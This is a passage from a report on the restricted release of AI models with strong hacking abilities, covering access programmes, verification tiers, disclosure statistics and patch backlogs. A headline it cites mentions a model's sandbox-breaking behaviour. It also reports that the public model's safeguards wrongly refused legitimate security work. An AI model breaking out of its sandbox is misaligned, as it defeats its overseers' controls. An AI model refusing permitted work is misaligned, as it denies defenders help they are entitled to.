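Much of this disagreement is about whether a developer can tell defenders from attackers at scale. A passport shows who an applicant is, but not what they will do with the model or who else might take over their account. OpenAI can cut off someone who misbehaves, but a single session may be enough to produce a working exploit. Identity checks are probably a stronger deterrent to people with something to lose, such as professional penetration testers, than to criminals with stolen documents.

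Choosing members by hand avoids some of that risk but can't reach many defenders. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members would make up one in a thousand of them.

OpenAI also restricted access in April, despite its objection. Anyone could apply for fewer refusals, but OpenAI decided who got GPT-5.4-Cyber, and AFP noted that it had not named any of its partners. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, but accepted that the permissive versions needed tighter control. The two companies were therefore partly discussing different cases, since Anthropic was defending limits on a model without adequate safeguards while OpenAI was defending broad access to models whose safeguards it considered adequate.

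Both companies also had money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to want more customers. Axios pointed out that selective access lets both companies earn money from their models' most dangerous abilities while presenting themselves as careful. These motives don't show which company was right about the risk.

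### One model in two versions

On 9 June, a week after writing that adequate safeguards didn't exist yet, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 was an upgrade for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that both versions share one base model, and that Mythos 5 drops Fable's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. When Fable blocked a risky request, it passed the user to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

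Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version, Fable. Anthropic probably did this by making the safeguards stronger but less precise. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work. In June, programmers who wanted help with ordinary code therefore got nearly the full model, but defenders who needed to test an exploit still had to be on Anthropic's list. The US government soon interrupted both releases with an export-control directive.

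Outsiders could get Mythos Preview only by stealing the model or breaking into a member's account. With Fable, anyone can buy access to the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep them from using its hacking skills. A reliable way around those safeguards would give attackers much of what Anthropic had reserved for members.

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next versions. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

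Meanwhile, Anthropic was looking for ways to let more defenders benefit from Mythos without giving them the model. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. It also planned to add the model to other companies' security tools. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, almost nine times the original donations.

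### Daybreak and the rollout of Astra

OpenAI already had a similar effort called Daybreak. In June it started a partner programme that let security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products and services. ITPro reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including the programming languages Python and Go, had joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative that helps maintainers go from finding flaws to fixing them.

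By August, the partners included large consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Sophos. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), a partner can use Daybreak Blue for a broad range of defensive work or Daybreak Red for more closely supervised work such as penetration testing. The partner's customers benefit from what the model finds but don't get access to it.

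This makes a few security companies the gatekeepers for everyone else. Four of the sixteen partners OpenAI names are also in Glasswing, and they are the four security companies above. The real overlap may be larger because most of Glasswing's members are unknown. Axios suggested watching whether companies with trusted access start building products that the rest of the industry can't match. If they do, an ordinary business would buy its protection from a company that OpenAI or Anthropic had picked. Corbet worried about a similar advantage after Meltdown.

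OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that no earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would make Astra available soon, but would give access for advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and later to other defenders through Daybreak Blue.

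A spokesperson described the first group to reporters as only a handful of partners, according to Fortune. The company was now choosing which defenders would go first, although it had earlier objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. This didn't strictly contradict its position, because it had already warned in April that future models would need stronger defences than current ones. But its argument for broad access had depended on safeguards being good enough for the model in question, and it evidently wasn't confident that they were good enough for Astra's strongest functions.

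### Anthropic opens applications

By contrast, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. An earlier version had given security professionals fewer refusals on Anthropic's less capable models. The new version includes Mythos and has three tiers. People apply for a tier with evidence of who they are and what they do. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood at the start of December.

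| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand |
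| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include the same models, so again the tier determines what a user can ask for. Higher tiers also require more precautions. Applicants for Red Team Access, for example, must confirm that they run background checks and that their staff work on devices the organisation controls. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer accepts long-lived access keys. These rules mainly guard against someone taking over an approved user's account.

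Existing members of Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the top tier, although Anthropic describes it as a tier for teams that attack critical systems with permission and tells most operators of critical infrastructure that they don't need it. A company that joined Glasswing to scan its own code would probably qualify only for a lower tier if it applied today. If so, it is in the top tier because Anthropic chose it months earlier, under criteria that Anthropic never fully published.

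On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost after the credits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

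In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the drop would come from legitimate requests that Fable 5.1 had wrongly blocked. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because safeguards that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

### Who was left out

Independent researchers could not join Glasswing unless they maintained open-source software. OpenAI let individuals verify themselves from February, but gave its most permissive models to a smaller group. In April, Anthropic promised security professionals a way to apply, but individuals could not apply to use Mythos itself until October, and then only in the lowest tier. That was six months after the launch, about as long as Lee and Barry estimate open-weight models take to catch up. Researchers who had to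 wait that long got much less of a head start than Glasswing's members.

Small firms faced a similar delay. Since October, a small penetration-testing company can get Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. If it has none, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A new firm without a track record therefore has to build one with weaker tools. Data storage rules exclude others. Anthropic requires most participants to let it store data about their use. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, only organisations exempt from data storage can currently take part.

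Anthropic named few members and no rejected applicants, so its announcements don't show whether groups missing from the published names, such as cryptocurrency companies and foreign central banks, asked and were refused, never asked, or joined without saying so. The same is true of most banks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, although according to AFP, media reported three days after the launch that the heads of major American banks had met the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to discuss the dangers of Mythos.

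Neither announcement stated a rule about companies controlled from China or Russia. The April announcement listed both countries, along with Iran and North Korea, as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic is unlikely to have admitted a company under Chinese or Russian control, but it has not documented any refusal.

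Two foreign bodies, NATO and ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency), received access in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Government teams can now apply for Red Team Access, and the published requirements don't limit it to American teams. However, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. A European grid operator that wants to test its own network with the most permissive version of the model therefore has to go through a review involving a foreign government.

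## Did early access make software safer?

The companies given early access to Claude Mythos Preview published far more flaws in their own software afterwards, including serious ones, and they don't seem to have become slower at fixing them. It is less clear that their users became safer, because attackers exploited about as many flaws in these companies' products after the launch as before, and no public data show how many users installed the fixes.

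Most of this evidence comes from one study by Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Until it appeared in November 2026, people mostly had to rely on counts of flaws.

### Counts of found and published flaws

On 22 May, six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

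Outsiders can't check the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws because most of the flaws were still secret, and Anthropic didn't explain how the partners rated them. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's staff examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. If the partners also relied on the model's own ratings, the true number of serious flaws they found might be closer to 6,000.

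The Firefox fixes are better documented. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 were high severity, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity flaw. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

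*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) calls all 271 flaws zero-days, but nobody knows how many of them an attacker could have used. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to find out. It assumes any serious memory error could be exploitable, because fixing the error takes less effort than proving it harmless. Firefox also runs each website's code in a restricted process, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

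Anthropic compared the 271 flaws with the 22 that Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But between the two releases, Mozilla had built its own system in which a model writes and runs a test to prove each suspected bug, and had begun running many copies of it in parallel. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. The increase therefore reflects a better method and more work as well as a better model.

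Mozilla wrote in its April announcement of the fixes, *The zero-days are numbered*, that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively". But a count of repaired bugs doesn't show how many are left, and Mozilla was still finding more in May.

Epoch AI counted only published flaws, each of which normally gets a CVE, a public record with a standard number. According to Epoch AI (2026), 21 large software makers and open-source projects published about 1,550 CVEs of high or critical severity in June and about 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement was about 490. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) had put the June total at more than 3.5 times the old record, but later changes to severity ratings raised that record, so the June total is now just over three times as high.

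CVE counts also depend on how each organisation keeps its records. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs its own staff found in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers, so its most productive month hardly shows up in Epoch AI's count. Linux, by contrast, began in 2024 to assign CVEs to thousands of bug fixes it had copied into older versions, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Even a perfect count wouldn't show what caused the rise. Epoch AI's 21 organisations include Glasswing launch partners such as Microsoft, but also other firms such as Adobe. Higher spending may also have contributed as much to the rise as a better model did. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's credits probably led to much more spending on the search, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as intensively. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer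 tool, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

This objection matters more for judging the model than for judging the programme, because the credits were part of what the partners received. Judging the programme requires knowing what would have happened without it.

### How Mosk estimated the effect

Mosk needed firms that resembled Glasswing's members but couldn't get the model. Such firms existed because Anthropic had, since September 2025, barred all companies controlled from China or Russia from using its models.

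He compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which announced on 19 May that it had joined) with 267 Chinese firms, ranging from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. The Chinese firms make similar products and could use Chinese AI models, but those were well behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Adding Russian firms made almost no difference because they had published only ten flaws in the period.

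The data come from the public CVE list and the American and Chinese national vulnerability databases. They cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The main analysis uses data from October 2025 to September 2026, the six months before the launch and the six months after it.

The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much disclosures changed at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the firms without it. For each firm and month, Mosk estimated

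log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

where *N* is the number of flaws in the firm's products published that month, and "access" is 1 once the firm has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as size. The month effect absorbs anything that changes disclosures everywhere at the same rate. What remains, *β*, is the extra change at the firms with access. The logarithm turns this into a comparison of growth rates, which makes sense because the 13 firms published an average of 29 flaws a month each before the launch, while the average Chinese firm published fewer than one. Adding 1 keeps months without any flaws in the calculation.

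The estimate of *β* is 0.784, meaning that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. For the average firm with access, that is about 36 more disclosed flaws a month. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 45% to 230%, which is wide partly because only 13 firms had access.

The change varied a lot among those 13 firms. Microsoft went from publishing about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google went from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation's count hardly changed. JPMorganChase published no flaws before or after, so the data can't show whether Mythos helped it.

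The increase included serious flaws. "High-impact" flaws, those with an above-median score for the damage they could do, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password or the victim's help roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. The rise came from flaws published within three months of being registered, so the firms weren't just clearing out old reports.

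### How much of the rise came from early access?

Anthropic chose the first members for the importance of their software, so large American firms with good security teams might have pulled ahead of Chinese firms even without the programme. To test this, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier and found an effect close to zero. When he allowed the 13 firms to have their own upward trend, the estimated rise fell from about 120% to about 100%. He also found no statistically significant difference in trends before the partners got the model, although the monthly estimates are too noisy to rule out a modest one.

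These tests make a gradual divergence unlikely, but they can't rule out another cause that began in the spring of 2026 and helped American firms and not Chinese ones. At least two model releases could have had this effect: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 23 April, both of which Chinese firms were barred from using.

When Mosk estimated a separate effect for the period since Opus 4.6, the rise he attributed to Mythos fell to about 63%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 158%. This estimate may be too low, because many partners already had Mythos in March, and he attributed any rise that month to Opus 4.6. He made no similar adjustment for GPT-5.5, which came out so soon after the Mythos launch that their effects are hard to separate in monthly data.

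A second comparison avoids some of this problem. It uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel, Fortinet and five banks. All 26 could buy the same public American models as the 13. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined Glasswing in June. By this measure, disclosures rose by only about 40%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5% to a rise of 107%.

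The lower figure is partly due to the shorter period. Even against the Chinese firms, the 13 were only about 27% ahead in their first month of access and 68% in their second, compared with the last month before any of them had the model. Most of the large increases came later.

Some of the 26 may have had access before June. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, yet Cloudflare is in the group that supposedly lacked access. Misclassifications like this would make the effect of access look too small. Cloudflare itself barely distorts the result, because it published no flaws in April or May. The bugs were in systems that Cloudflare runs itself, and a company can often repair its own servers without publishing anything. Counts of published flaws can therefore omit a large part of what the model found.

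At the average firm with access, the number of flaws credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct sign that Mythos produced something new. But reports from outside the firm also tripled, from 18 to 54, and account for more of the total increase. Many came from individuals with no listed employer, and independent researchers had no access to Mythos. These researchers may have been using public AI models or paying more attention to these firms' products.

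Early access therefore probably led to many more disclosures, but 120% is too high an estimate of the effect of Mythos alone. The figure better measures the combined advantage of Glasswing and other American AI over what Chinese firms could use.

China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. The method compares changes, so a constant difference between countries doesn't bias the estimate. But if China had started to suppress disclosures in April 2026, the American firms would have seemed to pull ahead.

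Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese companies published more flaws in their own products after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and other bodies also published more flaws in Chinese products. More independent researchers got credit for finding them. He accepts that public data could not reveal any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

### What happened to outside researchers?

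Large software makers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Once a company can search its own code with a better model, outsiders have fewer flaws left to find.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it, adjusting for how much each had reported before. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

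The 57% is a relative decline. The specialists fell behind everyone else, but the 13 firms did not receive fewer reports. At these firms, flaws reported by researchers active in 2024 roughly doubled, and those reported only by newcomers quadrupled.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 7% to 80%. Part of the decline may have started before Mythos, since the specialists' reports were already gradually falling during 2025. The effect per person is small, at about one fewer reported flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code.

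Mosk thinks some of Glasswing's benefit reached other companies this way, because the researchers moved to code that the vendors weren't yet searching with Mythos. This is plausible, but it can't have made up for much of the gap between firms with and without access. If each person found one flaw every two years, 981 people would shift about 40 flaws a month, while the 13 firms together published about 470 more.

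### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

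The share of flaws that attackers exploited could fall even if the number did not, because the firms were publishing many more flaws after the launch. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 380 a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms published 760 a month and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 0.9%, but users would face as many exploited flaws as before.

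In Microsoft's August release, for example, Marinho (2026) counted fixes for 418 flaws in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, and attackers were already exploiting one of them, or about 0.2%. Before the launch, Microsoft fixed an average of 100 flaws a month, and one exploited flaw in a release of that size would have been 1%.

The falling share of zero-days does show that attackers were not using most of the extra flaws, but the fall is partly a result of how the firms found them. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack. A code scan finds flaws that no attack has revealed, so more scanning lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

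If early access is removing flaws before attackers reach them, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall. Mosk found no fall, but he thinks it is too early to expect one. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

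The table gives his estimates for the 13 firms, with confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Outcome | Compared with | Level before the launch | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Chinese firms | 1.4% | −0.9 points | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Share exploited within one month | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.6% | −0.6 points | −1.7 to +0.4 |
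| Share exploited within three months | Chinese firms | 1.7% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to +0.3 |
| Share exploited within three months | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.9% | −1.2 points | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Number exploited within one month | Large non-Chinese firms | Not given | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Number exploited within three months | Large non-Chinese firms | About 6.5 a month | −34% | −68% to +38% |

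The share falls in all four estimates, but only two of the declines are statistically significant, and those two estimates use different time limits and comparison firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The Chinese comparison is especially fragile because it includes only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, against 59 at the 13 firms. Evidence of attacks also typically surfaces 175 days after publication for Chinese products, but on the day of publication for the 13 firms.

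The numbers are even less certain. Mosk's claim that they rule out a doubling of attacks holds for attacks within three months, but the interval for attacks within one month includes more than a doubling.

Still, there is no sign that attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures, though this was a real danger. The extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones. A widely used scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited, and the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets.

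If he is right, the result may not last, because AI can add to that capacity. His counts of exploited flaws include only those published up to May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Ament and colleagues used to turn Firefox fixes into exploits.

### From a fix to an installed patch

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the engineers who fix them. Mosk tested this with flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had passed on to software makers, because the programme records when it reports a flaw and publishes its advisory once the maker has shipped a fix. The firms with access did not become slower at fixing flaws than other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu still took a median of one day to pass other developers' fixes on to users.

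These measurements leave out flaws that were still waiting for a fix, so a company can repair the flaws it publishes as quickly as ever while its backlog grows. The 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. The two groups aren't the same, but the difference is big enough to suggest a backlog of unfixed flaws. Mosk accepts that fixing may now be the bottleneck.

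His data also do not cover the patch gap, because he measures what software makers disclosed and repaired, not the security of software in use. An organisation that relies on Microsoft's products had up to 418 flaws to patch in August alone.

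## Who hears of an AI-found software flaw before it is fixed?

Whoever runs the model hears of the flaw first. When Anthropic scans open-source software with Claude, it finds possible flaws that the software's developers may not know about. It then has to decide which ones to check, whom to tell and how soon.

### From the finder to the user

Anthropic sends candidate flaws to six outside security firms, giving priority to the most serious flaws. A firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, the people responsible for the code. The maintainers can't start on a repair until that report arrives.

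Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira of about nine weeks of Anthropic's flaw reports. Maintainers took a median of about five hours to reply, but only about 6% of the reported flaws had a patch at the end of the period.

Companies and projects that build the code into their own products wait next. Some may hear of the flaw under embargo, while others learn of it only when the patch appears. Willis calls their delay in adopting an available fix the "upstream patch gap". One flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can spread to 18 or more packages that other people distribute. Mythos Preview also found a way to forge website certificates by exploiting a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. A patch now exists, but each device's maker has to pass it on.

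Organisations that run a lot of software are the last to hear. Most begin serious work on a flaw when someone publishes an advisory, a notice describing the flaw and its fix. About 95% of the flaws in Tuskira's analysis had no advisory. Once an advisory is out, organisations test the patch, because it can break something else, for example by rejecting input that used to work. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and a company having a working fix in place.

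Glasswing's partners skip some of these steps when they scan their own code, because the company that finds a flaw also maintains the code. At first, the partners couldn't freely warn others about what they had found, but Anthropic changed this in May under pressure from lawmakers and others. In a letter to Anthropic quoted by Quartz (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

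### The developers' deadlines

Google's Project Zero and Anthropic tightened their disclosure policies in November 2026. Project Zero dropped the rule that gave users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would replace its 90-day limit with shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

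The table compares Project Zero's new policy with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) as it stood in July 2026.

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publication | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
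| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, with 7 more on request if a fix is under way | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | May publish without the maker's consent |
| Full technical details | Generally 30 days after a patch | At the deadline, patched or not | Usually only with the maker's consent |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if the maker is making progress | None, apart from rare exceptions for hardware | No deadline to extend |
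| Check before reporting | Generally a human researcher | Must be reproducible and have a demonstrated security impact | A security engineer |

If a company ships a patch 25 days after hearing of a serious flaw, Anthropic's new rules would normally give its users another 30 days before the full details come out. Google Project Zero's rules for 2028 would give them five days. Project Zero's earlier *90+30 policy* gave the example of a flaw patched on day 83, with details published on day 113. Under the Project Zero rules that replaced it, those details now come out on day 90.

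Project Zero's policy covers what its own team finds. Google also has an AI system for finding flaws, Big Sleep, which trialled the earlier policy, according to the summary site thenote.app. News accounts of the new deadlines don't mention Big Sleep.

OpenAI's policy gives it the most discretion. It can publish if a maker doesn't respond or doesn't act with enough care, and it can tell government response teams "in addition to, or instead of" the maker. A maintainer therefore knows that OpenAI will normally ask before publishing, but not how long it will wait before publishing without agreement.

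Anthropic has so far applied its deadlines less strictly than its policy states. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had still not disclosed after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue flaws of high or critical severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The policy also excludes AI findings that no human has reviewed, including those from the OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

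### How large is the backlog?

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source scans and a ledger of individual findings. Each ledger entry starts as a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check the details once Anthropic publishes them. The table combines these totals with May figures from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, the September count from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and October figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

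| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Checked by people | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,752 (rated high or critical by the model) | 1,596 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | Not given | At least 2,096 | Not given | 202 |
| 8 October | More than 29,000 | About 6,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

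By November, people had checked about one in six of the candidates. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known. Anthropic says many more are real flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report, so their maintainers may still not know about them.

The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This is why there could be more reports than findings that passed the firms' checks.

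Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic was sending about 21 reports a day, and maintainers were releasing about three patches a day.

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to most reports still being early in their 90-day window. By November, that explanation no longer applied to the first 1,596 reports, which were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60% would still have had no known fix. Anthropic also said that it misses some patches because maintainers release them without an advisory. This could account for part of the gap, but Anthropic accepted that it was adding to an overloaded system. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the shortage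 of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. Most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so no report could have prompted a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) likewise concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. Comparing fixes with the 5,087 reported flaws is fairer, but the result is still poor.

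VulnCheck also asked how 94.2% of reviewed findings could be valid when the ledger contained 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic counts a flaw as valid if it is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The percentage therefore shows that the model rarely reports nonexistent flaws, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers learn something new and useful from a report.

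None of this covers the flaws Glasswing's partners found in their own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some partners.

### What maintainers say

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly.

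Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity, but someone still had to read them all. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects probably benefit more from such reports, but they may have fewer people to handle them.

Project Zero's experience has been much better. Natalie Silvanovich, an engineer on the team, said that volunteer projects took under 30 days to fix every bug it reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes her praising the open-source community's response.

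The difference probably depends a lot on which bugs the maintainers receive. Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity whose impact it has demonstrated, whereas most of Anthropic's reports were not independently checked. Anthropic's serious findings took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average presumably excludes those not yet patched.

Flaws also get fixed faster when the finder owns the code. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by about the same date. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

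### How faster reporting can leave users worse off

A private report doesn't expose users by itself. The trouble is that it takes up maintainers' time and starts a countdown to publication.

Suppose a project receives 20 flaw reports a month, each with a 30-day deadline, and can fix five flaws a month. The finder will publish 15 unfixed flaws each month. Extending the deadline to 90 days delays the first publications, but soon after the first deadlines pass, the finder will again be publishing 15 unfixed flaws a month. The long-run number depends on how many reports arrive and how many flaws the project can fix, not on the length of the deadline.

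In practice it could be worse, because the project also has to spend time on false alarms. The project may also fix the flaw with the nearest deadline instead of the most dangerous one. Software makers raised this concern with Project Zero, and said some of them might stop trying if they couldn't meet an immediate deadline.

Holding reports back is also risky, because maintainers can't protect users from a flaw they don't know about, and an attacker may find it in the meantime. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to manage this by agreeing on a pace with each project before sending it large numbers of reports, and it includes a proposed patch where it can. A good patch saves the maintainer work, but they still have to review it and make sure it doesn't break anything.

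### What a patch gives away

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one, so a vague or missing advisory doesn't hide it for long. In June 2026, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Ament and colleagues later built Firefox exploits for about half that. Project Zero now plans as if attackers need no time, which it calls a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of their behaviour.

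These figures show what attackers could do, but most flaws are never attacked. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found evidence that attackers had used only two. The backlog hasn't yet led to a wave of known attacks on the flaws Anthropic reported. But most of those flaws are still private, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if their details came out before the fixes.

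### Is 90 days too long?

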